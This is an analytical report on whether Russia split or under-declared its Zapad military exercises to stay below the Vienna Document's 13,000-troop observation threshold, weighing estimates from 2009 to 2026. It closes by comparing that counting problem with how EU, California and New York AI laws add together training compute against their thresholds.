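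The Estonian service also used 200,000 for 2021, after listing 15,000 for 2009, 75,000 for 2013 and 100,000 for 2017, and concluded that the exercises had grown steadily. But the 2021 figure is Russia's own, and the 2017 figure matches the forecasts that later counts did not support. The apparent doubling between 2017 and 2021 may come entirely from this change of source.

Norberg and Simpson argued for a number of this size in a study they completed before Ilyin spoke. Russia had about 900,000 servicemen and stationed most of its forces west of the Urals. Their training needs were roughly the same every year, so it made little sense for half of the annual exercises to be a fraction of the size of the others. They concluded that a strategic exercise always has hundreds of thousands of participants. They also wrote that it would be "sensational" if Russia stated a figure of 100,000 to 150,000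 for Zapad 2021, and within weeks Russia stated a higher one.

Their argument uses the totals for exercises in the east as a baseline, but those totals come from the same defence ministry whose data the study treated with caution. The study also noted that the totals probably include headquarters and supply staff far from any range. For Vostok 2018, the ministry claimed 300,000 participants but told diplomats that up to 25,000 Russian soldiers would be at Tsugol, the site of the main event.

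Kofman thought the figure of 200,000 was inflated and called Zapad "Europe's largest 'small' exercise". The ministry might have invented the number or counted every unit connected to the exercise in some way over several months, along with civil defence workers and the National Guard. Kofman also considered the figure of 300,000 for Vostok 2018 many times too high.

In Rochan Consulting's *Zapad-2021 Strategic-Operational exercise* (2021), the Polish defence analyst Konrad Muzyka tried to work out how Russia could reach 200,000 participants. Every ground unit from the Western and Southern districts might be enough, but not all of them would take part. The other way was to count all the spring, summer and autumn exercises that prepared Russia for a war with NATO. Those included a National Guard exercise in July and a drill near Arkhangelsk in which nuclear industry workers and local officials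 responded to a radiation accident. On that basis, Muzyka thought Ilyin might have been telling the truth.

Muzyka offered a much smaller benchmark for ground troops, taken from an earlier deployment. In March and April 2021, during the build-up around Ukraine, Russia had sent 20 to 25 battalion tactical groups (battalions reinforced with tanks and artillery) to training ranges in the west and south. Muzyka estimated that these groups had 18,000 to 23,000 soldiers in total and thought Zapad would probably exceed that.

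Both analysts also doubted that only 2,500 Russians were in Belarus. Muzyka cited three battalion tactical groups that had arrived by late August, with extra artillery and probably airborne troops to follow. Gerasimov said in 2016 that each group had 600 to 900 soldiers, so three would have 1,800 to 2,700. This evidence made the official figure doubtful, but the three groups alone did not disprove it.

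Russia's equipment figures fit the 12,700 troops it declared to the OSCE better than the figure of 200,000. The delegation reported 760 pieces of military equipment for the 200,000 troops, or one for every 263 people. At Vostok 2018 there was one for every eight. With 12,700 troops, the ratio would be one for every 17, which is normal for a Russian exercise. The ministry seems to have combined a very broad count of people with a narrow count of weapons.

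If the large number was propaganda and the small one was evasion, neither gives the size of the exercise, and the gap between them does not measure how many troops Russia hid. A Western government that dismisses the 200,000 figure as exaggerated cannot consistently cite it as a Russian admission. Even an accurate total of 200,000 people over several months would not prove a breach, because it would not show the most troops taking part at any one time.

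But the Vienna Document's threshold for observation, 13,000 troops, is only 6.5 per cent of the public total of 200,000. If Russia exaggerated that total tenfold, there were still 20,000 participants, and if two-thirds of them were land troops in the field together, observers should have been there. One can therefore reject the public total and still doubt the one given to the OSCE. Gerasimov's figure for Mulino and the arithmetic of the notified troops are stronger evidence for that doubt.

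### Zapad 2025

The next Zapad took place from 12 to 16 September 2025, while much of the Russian army was fighting in Ukraine. Russian state media had at first reported that about 13,000 troops would take part. In May a Belarusian general announced a cut of nearly half, according to The Moscow Times (2025), and Belarus moved its part of the exercise away from the western border.

It is unclear what the figure of 13,000 covered. Chatham House's *Zapad 2025* (2025) applies it to the Belarusian part. Zhdanova (2025), the head of Russia's delegation in Vienna, applied it to the whole exercise when addressing the OSCE in June (*Об учении Запад-2025*, "On the Zapad-2025 exercise"). If Chatham House is right, the reduction concerned only the Belarusian part and left the size of the Russian part open.

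Half of 13,000 is also below the notification threshold of 9,000, as Jamestown Foundation's *Belarus downsizes Zapad 2025 to reduce escalation risks* (2025) pointed out. Belarus nevertheless sent details of the exercise on 31 July and invited observers from every Vienna Document state, according to BelTA's *Belarus’ Defense Ministry* (2025).

On the last day of Zapad 2025, Putin visited Mulino and said a total of 100,000 service personnel were taking part. The Kremlin's transcript of his speech, *Zapad-2025 joint strategic exercise* (2025), also lists 41 training grounds, about 10,000 pieces of weapons and equipment, and more than 247 vessels. AFP's *Putin says 100,000 troops take part in Belarus-Russia drills* (2025) reported his total alongside Belarus's figure of 7,000 troops for its own stage of the exercise.

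Russian diplomats used a small number for Zapad both before and after the speech. In June Zhdanova told the OSCE that Zapad would be between 2 and 15 times smaller than NATO's Defender exercises, whose size the speech put at 25,000 to 90,000 people. By Putin's count, Zapad was larger than any of them. On 24 September, eight days after Putin spoke, the delegation's deputy head complained about a group of NATO exercises with some 60,000 personnel. Bushuev (2025), in *Russia’s military transparency and NATO countries’ provocative military activities*, described their scale as almost ten times that of Zapad, which would put Zapad at little more than 6,000 personnel.

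Lithuania's estimate lies between the two. In August its deputy defence minister, Tomas Godliauskas, expected 30,000 troops, according to Arms Control Association's *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations* (2025). After the exercise, Lithuania's State Security Department estimated up to 30,000 in *During the strategic exercise Zapad 2025 Russia applied lessons learned in Ukraine* and judged Putin's total to be several times too high. Both figures come from the same government, and the second may repeat the first. Neither source shows how many of the 30,000 were land troops.

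The Polish Institute of International Affairs drew the opposite conclusion in *Zapad 2025* (2025), arguing that Putin's total proved both countries had deliberately understated the exercise, since Belarus had declared only about 8,000. But the 8,000 covered Belarus alone, while Putin's total covered 41 land and sea ranges in both countries. The two numbers are compatible if more than 90,000 people were in Russia or at sea. The institute also said that Putin might have manipulated the total, in which case it would not be evidence that the declared figure was too low.

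Representatives of 23 countries watched the Belarusian stage. They included two US Air Force officers and guests from Turkey and Hungary, according to The Moscow Times' *US military officers visit Belarus to observe Zapad 2025 exercises* (2025). The OSCE sent someone from its Conflict Prevention Centre. Most NATO and EU states did not respond to the invitation, and Belarusian diplomats told TASS that some NATO attachés had withdrawn at the last moment on instructions from home. Those governments gave up a chance to check the Belarusian figure, but their observers could not have checked Putin's, because the invitation covered only the stage in Belarus.

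Bushuev also accused Poland of using two figures. He said Poland had told the OSCE that about 8,000 troops would take part in its exercise Iron Defender 2025, while a Polish deputy defence minister spoke of 30,000 on television. If his account is accurate, the gap may have an innocent explanation, such as a public total that included sailors, airmen and troops who trained at different times. Russia could offer the same explanation for its own figures. A difference between the public and notified totals therefore justifies asking for a breakdown, but does not prove a breach.

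### Reasons to publish a large total

Declaring a small number keeps observers away, but announcing a large one serves other purposes. In 2016 the finance ministry wanted to cut defence spending by 6 per cent, and the Jamestown Foundation suggested that Gerasimov had announced 120,000 participants to help the army resist the cut. Its analyst nevertheless took 120,000 to be the true number. An army that wants more money may have as much motive to stop hiding its real size as to exaggerate it.

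Kofman pointed to prestige as a motive for the inflated 2021 figures. Russian commanders probably hoped that Western media would repeat the figures, which would confirm the scale and success of the exercise. Muzyka noticed, however, that the Western press paid little attention to the figure of 200,000.

In 2025 Russia had to show that it could still threaten NATO while fighting in Ukraine. Lithuania's intelligence service thought it highly likely that Putin chose the figure of 100,000 to deter and to demonstrate power. PISM linked it to Putin's statement, shortly after the exercise, that 700,000 Russian soldiers were fighting in Ukraine. Together, the two figures were meant to suggest an army that could operate in two theatres at once.

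### Does Russia report large numbers only where the rules do not apply?

*NATO Review* based its charge of splitting on a comparison between districts. It argued that Russia reported numbers large enough for a major war only in the Eastern and Central districts, which the magazine treated as outside the zone of application. The table below combines the magazine's figures with those that Norberg and Simpson collected for 2018 to 2020 and those from later announcements.

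| Year | Exercise | Host district in the zone? | Official figure | Other official total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Kavkaz | yes | 8,000 | 15,000, afterwards |
| 2009 | Zapad | yes | 11,900 | – |
| 2010 | Vostok | no | 20,000 | – |
| 2011 | Tsentr | partly | 12,000 | – |
| 2012 | Kavkaz | yes | 8,000 | – |
| 2013 | Zapad | yes | 11,920 | 22,300, with Belarusians |
| 2014 | Vostok | no | 100,000 | 155,000 |
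| 2015 | Tsentr | partly | 95,000 | – |
| 2016 | Kavkaz | yes | 12,500 | over 120,000, afterwards |
| 2017 | Zapad | yes | 12,700 | – |
| 2018 | Vostok | no | 300,000 | – |
| 2019 | Tsentr | partly | 128,000 | – |
| 2020 | Kavkaz | yes | 79,500 | – |
| 2021 | Zapad | yes | up to 12,700 | 200,000 |
| 2025 | Zapad | yes | about 7,000, in Belarus | 100,000 |
| 2026 | Tsentr | partly | 47,000 | – |

The main figures up to 2017 largely support the magazine's claim. All six exercises inside the zone had official figures below 13,000, and four of those figures were between 11,900 and 12,700. Both exercises in the Eastern district had figures above the threshold.

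Tsentr 2011 does not fit the pattern, because Russia announced only 12,000 troops for it, the same number the magazine estimated. The Central district was also partly inside the zone, but neither way of classifying it makes both exercises fit. If the district counts as inside, the 12,000 of 2011 fits but the 95,000 of 2015 does not, and if it counts as outside, only the 2015 figure fits. The share of each exercise that took place west of the Urals might explain the difference, but the magazine's table does not give locations.

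A simpler explanation is that Russian exercises were small everywhere at the time. Norberg and Simpson suggest that the army, then reorganising, tested its command system first and added large numbers of troops later. Even Vostok 2010, far outside the zone, had only 20,000. The evidence for the pattern therefore comes mostly from 2013 to 2019, when the three exercises inside the zone had official figures of around 12,000 and the four others had 95,000 or more.

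Russia may have created part of that contrast by exaggerating the size of its eastern exercises. If Kofman is right about Vostok 2018, the real difference between eastern and western exercises was much smaller than the official difference. The magazine's estimates are not an independent check, because its 155,000 for Vostok 2014 matches the number Norberg and Simpson attribute to the Russian defence ministry, and its 120,000 for Kavkaz 2016 matches Gerasimov's.

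That last figure also contradicts the magazine's argument, since Gerasimov announced it for an exercise inside the zone. Russia also announced 79,500 for Kavkaz 2020, 200,000 for Zapad 2021 and 100,000 for Zapad 2025. The magazine mentions reports of about 150,000 troops in snap exercises in the Western district, to which the rule on advance notice did not apply. Russia does, then, publish large numbers for exercises in Europe. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that it keeps the figures it presents under the Vienna Document below the observation threshold.

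For a time Russia was also cautious about the equipment numbers it announced. It gave only 930 pieces for Kavkaz 2020 and 760 for Zapad 2021, compared with 21,000 for Tsentr 2019. Putin abandoned that caution in 2025 by announcing 10,000.

The latest exercise in the series, Tsentr 2026, began on 28 September 2026. Putin said it involved 47,000 troops at 11 ranges and in the Caspian Sea, a little over a third of the figure for 2019, according to Associated Press' *Putin observes military drills in the Urals involving troops from China* (2026). About 6,000 of them took part in the final phase at the Chebarkul range in the Urals, which delegations from 55 countries watched.

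## Whether Russia broke the Vienna Document, and proposals to close the gap

No court or neutral body has ruled on any Zapad exercise, because the Vienna Document does not provide for one. The charge that Russia and Belarus should have invited observers is still precise enough to test. It runs as follows:

1. The activities that took place at the same time served one scenario.
2. One operational command ran them.
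3. Together they put at least 13,000 countable troops in the field inside the zone of application.
4. The hosts therefore had to invite observers from every OSCE state.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. Russia needs to rebut only one of them, and the easiest one to rebut differs from exercise to exercise.

### One scenario

The best-known evidence for 2017 is General Oleg Salyukov's remark, quoted in NATO's magazine, that Russia had "displayed only part of the exercise" and had used many ranges. This sounds like an admission that Zapad was larger than the announced event, and it is consistent with the NATO spokesperson's statement that the activities across Russia formed a single strategic exercise.

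Salyukov may have meant something more innocent, that the guests saw only one range out of several. The official exercise already used nine training grounds, and the attachés Russia invited saw a visitors' day near St Petersburg. The quoted passage gives no troop numbers and names no undeclared range.

On 26 October 2017, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said that the numbers, scale and scope of Zapad had differed from what Russia had briefed. Alexander Grushko, Russia's ambassador to NATO, replied that NATO countries were "counting all the military activities that took place in the Russian Federation" as part of Zapad (Nordwall, 2017, *NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games*). He added that there was no proof for NATO's claims.

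Grushko's objection is a good one against the highest estimates. According to Nordwall, NATO was still speaking of nearly 100,000 troops between the Arctic and eastern Ukraine, about twice as many as the most detailed counts found. But the declared figure was only 300 below the threshold for observers. Grushko could be right about almost all the troops NATO had added, but if 300 of them were land troops in the same exercise, it would still have required observers.

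The first premise is easier to defend for the other years. In 2009, NATO's staff thought that Zapad and Ladoga followed one scenario. In 2013, the official story linked the fighting in Belarus with the fleet's operations off Kaliningrad. In 2021, Russia's own delegation told the OSCE that there was a single scenario.

### One operational command

The best evidence for the second premise would be the orders that units received, but foreign governments rarely see those, so critics argue from how Russia organises its exercises. According to NATO's magazine, each annual exercise tests whether the host district can fight in its own region, whether the other districts can mobilise to support it, and whether the General Staff can direct the whole. If that is right, giving each part its own headquarters does not make the parts independent.

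Lee Litzenberger, deputy head of the US mission to NATO until 2017, made a similar argument in the War on the Rocks article *Beyond Zapad 2017*. Litzenberger wrote that Russia typically holds exercises side by side and assigns them to separate commands, as it had in its last three annual exercises.

Russia can answer that the Vienna Document requires a single *operational* command. A general staff supervises everything an army does, so its supervision does not make separate drills one exercise. NATO's description also covers the purpose of the exercises but does not show who gave the orders in a particular year.

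The two sides argued about this phrase in 2021. Russia's defence ministry had said that no more than 6,400 servicemen would be under a single operational command. Two days before the exercise, in the US Mission to the OSCE's *AOB Statement on Russian ZAPAD-21* (2021), American diplomats asked Russia to explain how it understood the term, since its usage seemed to differ from the conventional one. They argued that "exercise activity" was broader than the "maneuvers" covered by the ministry's figure. They also asked why Russia had not announced Zapad by November 2019, as the rule on exercises above 40,000 troops requires.

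The last question assumed that more than 40,000 of the publicly announced 200,000 people were countable troops, which nobody had shown. The first was harder for Russia to answer. Its delegation later said that the two countries' chiefs of general staff had directed the exercise, which made it hard to see why only 6,400 people had been under one command. The American position also had a weakness, because the guidance that US forces received in 2022 counts each self-contained exercise separately, even within a series. The position is consistent with that guidance only if Zapad 2021 was one self-contained exercise, with one headquarters assigning the missions.

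The premise that the exercises had a common command is the weakest part of the argument for 2009, because the evidence for it is an assessment that the two exercises shared a command centre. It is also the easiest part for Russia to dispute for 2013, because the two accounts of the command give different locations for the headquarters. Both accounts could be right if each half of the exercise had its own command, but the shared name, dates and scenario make separate commands unlikely.

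### At least 13,000 countable troops

Once Zapad 2013 counts as one exercise, its size is hardly in dispute, since the two governments declared 22,300 troops between them. In 2017 they declared 12,700 troops for a single exercise, so the first two premises need no further proof for the announced ranges. The charge then depends on Igor Sutyagin's estimate for RUSI, which implies that about 17,300 people were on those ranges. Russia can reply that he estimated unit strengths from public reports, or that some of the units were there for other drills.

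In 2021 the dispute was over which troops counted under the Vienna Document. Russia and Belarus said that it covered at most 12,700 of them, 6,400 in Russia and 6,300 in Belarus. But according to the US Mission to the OSCE, Russia's formal notification gave a figure of about 7,500. If those were all land troops on Russian soil, adding the 6,300 in Belarus brings the total to about 13,800, enough to require observers. The US Mission's statement did not include this calculation or specify what the 7,500 covered. If the figure included the 2,500 Russians in Belarus, whom Belarus had already counted, the total falls to about 11,300.

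| Exercise | Best version of the charge | Weakest premise |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Zapad and Ladoga were one exercise | one command |
| 2013 | the halves in Belarus and Kaliningrad were one exercise | one command |
| 2017, announced ranges | more troops were there than the governments declared | 13,000 countable troops |
| 2017, all of Russia | the activities in several districts were one exercise | one command |
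| 2021 | the governments left out troops who count | 13,000 countable troops |
| 2025 | the Russian and Belarusian stages together passed the threshold | 13,000 countable troops |

The case that Russia broke the Vienna Document is strongest for 2013, when the hosts very probably failed to invite observers as required. It is fairly strong for the announced ranges in 2017. It remains unproven for 2009, and the published numbers for 2021 are too close to the threshold to decide. Neither Putin's total for 2025 nor the Lithuanian estimate separates land troops from the rest.

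Litzenberger also argues from Russia's record. NATO officials said that Russia had declared every exercise since 1991 to be below 13,000 troops, and OSCE data showed that it had never hosted an observation for an exercise above that number. This record suggests that the threshold influences what Russia declares, but it does not prove a breach, because a state may plan its exercises to stay just under the limit. Two of Litzenberger's three examples are also weak, since Vostok 2014 took place outside the zone and the district that hosted Tsentr 2015 lies only partly inside it.

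### The allies disagree in 2009

NATO governments have never fully agreed on whether Russia broke the Vienna Document. When they discussed Zapad and Ladoga on 18 November 2009, the German representative said German experts had found no formal violation. The US ambassador, Ivo Daalder, thought "a case could be made" that Russia had violated its commitments by not allowing observers. The US Mission to NATO's cable about the discussion does not give either side's legal reasoning.

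The German finding is hard to reconcile with the figures NATO staff presented at the meeting, which put each exercise above 13,000 troops. Germany may have doubted those figures or subtracted sailors and airmen. It may also have considered only whether Russia had split one exercise in two, and accepted that Russia had two separate commands.

Germany's representative said that the scope and purpose of the exercises did not fit the relationship NATO wanted, but also reminded the allies that NATO had opposed a lower threshold for observers. Italy warned against dramatising the exercises and complained that confidence-building was a "two way street". Poland and other eastern members were angrier with NATO, which they thought had responded too weakly. Daalder advised against tit-for-tat and wanted NATO to be as open as possible about its own exercises.

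A week later the allies put their concerns to Russia's ambassador, Dmitri Rogozin. According to the US Mission to NATO's *NATO-Russia* (2009), Rogozin replied that Russia had invited international observers although it was not legally obliged to. The Polish ambassador complained that Russia would not discuss the exercises openly, and Estonia asked it to use common sense. NATO's secretary general said the exercises' scale and scenario were contrary to the spirit of cooperation, a milder charge than breaking the rules. NATO's magazine used similar language in 2017, accusing Russia of violating the Vienna Document's "spirit and intent".

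### American compliance reports

The US State Department publishes a yearly report on how other states keep their arms control commitments. In the 2020 edition, which covers 2019, it criticised Russia's "selective implementation" of the Vienna Document and the loss of transparency about its military activities. The failures it listed were missing data on units and equipment, such as forces in Georgia's breakaway regions and two types of combat aircraft. It listed no under-declared exercise, though 2019 was not a Zapad year. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* summarised a similar charge of selective application in the 2022 edition.

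The 2020 report also says that Azerbaijan had publicly announced two exercises of up to 10,000 personnel each, above the notification threshold of 9,000. When the United States raised the matter, Azerbaijan answered that the totals included people and equipment outside the Vienna Document's scope, which is also Russia's defence. The US State Department found only that Azerbaijan had ignored a separate duty to announce at least one major exercise a year, and did not accuse it of exceeding the threshold.

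The findings became much firmer after the invasion of Ukraine. The US State Department (2023) found that in early 2022 Russia had failed to announce its concentration of forces around Ukraine or to invite observers. It found the same failures by Belarus, which hosted about 19 Russian battalion tactical groups. For other groupings near Ukraine, the department assumed that each battalion tactical group had 750 soldiers, 30 armoured vehicles and 18 guns. At those rates, the 19 groups in Belarus had about 14,250 soldiers, 570 armoured vehicles and 342 guns, which exceeds three observation thresholds. Even if the estimate of soldiers were a tenth too high, the vehicles and guns would still exceed their thresholds.

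This case avoids the main difficulties of the Zapad cases. The department relied on the rule for concentrations of troops, so it did not have to show that scattered drills formed one exercise. The forces in Belarus were also in one area, and they later invaded Ukraine. Belarus had claimed that Union Resolve, its exercise with Russia, was called without notice and was below the thresholds. The department found no evidence for the first claim. The breaches of 2022 make Russia's earlier assurances less credible, but they do not show what happened at any Zapad exercise.

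### Do NATO's exercises pass the same test?

Russian officials answer criticism of Zapad by pointing to NATO's own exercises. Rogozin told the allies in 2009 that they held many more exercises than Russia, and that Ukraine alone would hold eight in 2010 with more than 7,000 troops each. In 2025 Russia's delegation added up the personnel in a group of NATO exercises, about 60,000 in total, and compared that figure with Zapad. Russia was implicitly accusing NATO of linking its exercises while treating them as separate under the Vienna Document.

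The three premises apply to NATO as they do to Russia. If one headquarters ran several allied exercises on the same days for the same scenario, the hosts should add up the land troops. But a total of 60,000, whether for NATO or for Zapad, does not show who commanded them. Rogozin's Ukrainian example, eight exercises of 7,000 troops that would each fall below the notification threshold, is weaker still. He did not say that they would overlap, and Ukraine is not a NATO member.

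NATO states have a better record than Russia of admitting observers to exercises they declare as large. Litzenberger cites Saber Guardian 2017, a US-led exercise with some 25,000 troops, and foreign observers also attended NATO's Trident Juncture in Norway in 2018. This does not prove that the allies never split an exercise, but even if they did, that would not excuse Russia, because each host owes invitations to all the other states.

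### Invitations and inspections

Belarus has been more open than Russia. It told an OSCE meeting in March 2009 that it had invited observers to an exercise the previous autumn. It invited observers from four neighbours to Zapad 2009 and Zapad 2013, and in 2025 it invited every state participating in the Vienna Document. These invitations let foreigners see training that they had no right to observe under the official figures.

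Voluntary invitations do not replace an observation under the Vienna Document. When Belarus announced Union Resolve in February 2022, it invited only Latvia and Lithuania, and only for the last three of the exercise's eleven days. Lithuania replied that voluntary measures could not replace Vienna Document commitments, and American diplomats had told Russia nearly the same before Zapad 2021. An invitation from Belarus also covers only the Belarusian stage, so it cannot settle a dispute about the total size of a joint exercise.

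For Kavkaz 2016, Russia invited attachés in Moscow to a one-day briefing in Crimea, according to Litzenberger. Attachés from NATO countries stayed away because attending might have looked like accepting Russia's annexation of the peninsula.

Inspections depend less on the host's goodwill, but they could not answer the main question either. The Danish, Lithuanian and Norwegian inspectors who visited Kaliningrad during Zapad 2013 could compare what they saw with the 9,400 troops declared there. Even if the numbers matched, the inspectors could not tell from them whether the 12,900 troops in Belarus belonged to the same exercise.

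An inspection would have been more useful in 2017. Sutyagin's list implies about 4,500 troops at the Luga range alone, while Russia declared 2,500 for its whole territory. Four inspectors with two days at Luga might have noticed that many soldiers. Russia could still have said some of them were there for another exercise, and the dispute would again have been about the first two premises.

Hosts can also keep inspectors out. The US State Department recorded that in January 2022 Russia accepted a Latvian inspection near Bryansk, close to Belarus and Ukraine, and cancelled it ten days later because of COVID-19. Belarus turned down a Latvian request on the same grounds in February. The Vienna Document lets a state refuse for *force majeure* but does not define the term. Belarus and Russia had asked for a definition in 2009. Switzerland supported them, recalling that Tajikistan had turned inspectors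 away in 2007 over bad weather and an energy crisis.

The Treaty on Open Skies offered another way to check an exercise, because it allowed members to photograph each other's territory from unarmed observation aircraft. In September 2019 Russia refused to let an American and Canadian crew fly over the Tsentr exercise, citing safety. According to the US State Department, Russia's notice closed the airspace only up to 27,000 feet, but Russia still refused when the crew offered to fly at 37,000 feet. The United States left the treaty in November 2020, and Russia later decided to leave as well.

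### Lower thresholds

In March 2009, six months before Zapad 2009, Russia and Belarus called for compulsory notice of exercises below the existing thresholds. Russia argued that the chapters on notification and observation had become "practically dead letters", so states should either lower the threshold or drop the requirement, according to the US Mission to the OSCE's *AIAM March 3-4* (2009). Britain and the Netherlands opposed the change.

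In 2012 the states took a small step by agreeing that a state with no exercise large enough to notify must announce at least one major exercise below the thresholds each year. Russia initiated the decision, according to *The Future of the Vienna Document*, a study for the PIR Center (Shakirov, 2019). The draft resolution before the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly that summer went further and asked for lower thresholds in general. Its Lithuanian author argued that the existing thresholds did not give commanders a suitable level of transparency.

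Lowering the threshold for observers to 9,000 troops would have made them mandatory at each half of Zapad 2013 and at Zapad 2017, even by the declared figures. But Russia and Belarus could have responded by declaring 8,700 troops in 2017 instead of 12,700, or by dividing the exercise further. In 2021 the lower threshold would have mattered only if the two halves were counted together, because neither government admitted to as many as 9,000 countable troops.

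### Adding linked exercises together

The Deep Cuts Commission's *The implications of the state of conventional arms control for European security* argues that widening the Vienna Document's limited scope would do more to make large exercises transparent than lowering the thresholds would. One way to widen it would be an aggregation rule, under which states count linked exercises together even if they have separate commands.

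It is difficult to define when two exercises are linked. A rule based on a common scenario would depend on evidence held by the host. A rule based on dates and distance would be easier to check, and could have covered Zapad and Ladoga in 2009 regardless of who commanded them. But it would also count unrelated overlapping drills as one exercise, including NATO's. States could reduce that problem by letting a host show that two exercises were unrelated, which would at least require it to explain its command arrangements.

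Such a rule would still not cover exercises called without warning to the troops if those exercises kept their exemptions. The US Mission to the OSCE considers these exercises the most alarming kind and has accused Russia of exploiting their special treatment.

### More and better inspections

At the March 2009 meeting, Norway proposed doubling the quota of evaluation visits, in which foreign officers check a unit against the yearly data. Governments that had run out of these visits were using inspections instead, so more evaluations would leave more inspections for exercises. Denmark wanted to increase inspection teams from four members to five. Greece, Kazakhstan and Slovakia worried about the cost, but Denmark and Norway replied that evaluations were cheaper than inspections.

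The Netherlands opposed higher quotas. It complained that states used up the existing inspections on minor activities and had none left for significant ones, and it suggested a gentlemen's agreement not to misuse inspections. For an exercise held every September, such an agreement would help more than adding a fifth inspector, but neither would let inspectors see who was giving the orders.

### Why Russia refuses a new text

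After 2014 the two sides switched positions, with Western governments wanting a stricter Vienna Document and Russia opposing one. The states can change the text only by consensus, so Russia's refusal blocked a reissue when they met on 9 November 2016. Western governments tried again in December 2018, but Russia still refused.

In its *Comment by the Information and Press Department on the US Report* (2019), the Russian Foreign Ministry said it would hold a substantive discussion of the Vienna Document only if NATO gave up its policy of containing Russia and the states jointly decided the future of limits on conventional forces. Shakirov adds that Moscow thought a new text would wrongly suggest that cooperation with the West was continuing as normal.

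Western states had used a similar argument earlier. In 2007 Russia suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. Some governments then refused to negotiate on the Vienna Document, and in March 2009 the United States doubted that reopening it was wise while the suspension lasted. Russia's condition is therefore not unusual, but it also suits Russia, because the current text lets it hold Zapad without observers as long as its figures go unchallenged.

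Shakirov thought Russia could meet some of the criticism without a new text, by holding one large exercise with full observation and being more open about exercises called without notice. Russia would have given up little by doing so. One observed exercise would have given foreign officers a trustworthy count to compare with Russia's usual figures, though it would not have resolved the earlier disputes.

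### Russia's participation since 2022

In 2012 the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly stated that Russia had temporarily stopped implementing the Vienna Document. The Assembly may have confused it with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which Russia had suspended, since Shakirov wrote in 2019 that no state had suspended the Vienna Document. Russia stopped most of its participation in the Vienna Document after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

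According to the US State Department (2025), Russia last supplied the annual data on its forces in December 2021. In January 2024 it told the OSCE that it would send none for that year, because several states had suspended their own obligations towards Russia over the invasion. It also missed the December 2024 deadline for the 2025 data. Russia's COVID-19 pause on inspections and other visits was still officially in force at the end of 2024, and no state had tried to carry one out there that year. The department had no new complaints about Belarus's conduct in 2024.

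Russia remains in the forum, and its diplomats spoke about Zapad at the OSCE in 2025. It also still admits guests to exercises on its own terms, as it did at Tsentr in 2026. But foreign governments estimating the size of a Russian exercise from the units involved now have to rely on unit strengths that Russia last reported before the war.

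## What AI laws count as one training run

The European Union, California and New York place extra duties on AI developers when training a model takes more than a set amount of computation. As with military exercises under the Vienna Document, it can be hard to decide what to count together, because a developer can train a model in stages, build it from separate parts or share the work with another company. The laws are firmer about training in stages than the Vienna Document is about exercises, but their wording is harder to apply to other ways of dividing the work.

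### Measuring training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. For a language model, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

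Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 10 per cent below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Training on another 2 trillion tokens would add 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and take the total just over the threshold.

The formula suits training on a fixed body of text but does not cover everything a developer does to produce a model. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model makes many attempts at a task, all of which take computation, and the developer rewards the good ones. Developers also run small experiments, abandon failed runs and use other models to write training material. Deciding which of this work to count is much like deciding whether to include airborne or interior troops in an exercise's total.

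### Why lawmakers use compute

Lawmakers mainly want to cover the most capable models, but capabilities are hard to measure and may become clear only after training. Developers can, however, estimate compute before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that training compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily, but they also call it an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

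The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the state's definitions, to consider whether developers can tell early and easily if the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. These aims can conflict with a thorough count. A single training run is the simplest thing to measure but also the easiest to split. Counting all related work would make splitting harder, but outsiders would need to know much more to check the total.

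President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first American compute threshold. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order had no clause on whether compute used in later fine-tuning should be added to that of the original training. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

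### The European rule

The EU applies its AI Act using two thresholds for training compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer must document the model and have a copyright policy. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act itself presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and the developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

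Both figures are less decisive than the Vienna Document's threshold of 13,000 troops. A chess program that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train is not a general-purpose model, because it can do only one thing. The developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can contest its classification as a model with systemic risk, and the Commission can apply that classification to a model below 10²⁵.

The higher threshold applies to the "cumulative" amount of computation used to train the model. Under Recital 111 of the Act, this includes computation used for methods meant to improve the model before its release, such as pre-training (the first and usually largest stage), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Act therefore has an explicit rule for adding these stages together.

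Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The law firm Freshfields points out that the notice may therefore be due before training ends. For example, a developer that plans a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP cannot wait until the model is finished to notify the Commission.

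The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider (the Act's term for the company responsible for a model) if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes a significant change when the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. According to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (Slaughter and May), companies that cannot know or estimate the original figure use fixed thresholds instead. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) noted that the Commission expected few current modifications to be this large.

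The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so developers can be more certain about how the Act will be enforced than any state can be about what "single operational command" means.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to foundation models, which are broadly trained and can be adapted to many tasks. A foundation model counts as a "frontier model" if its training takes more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

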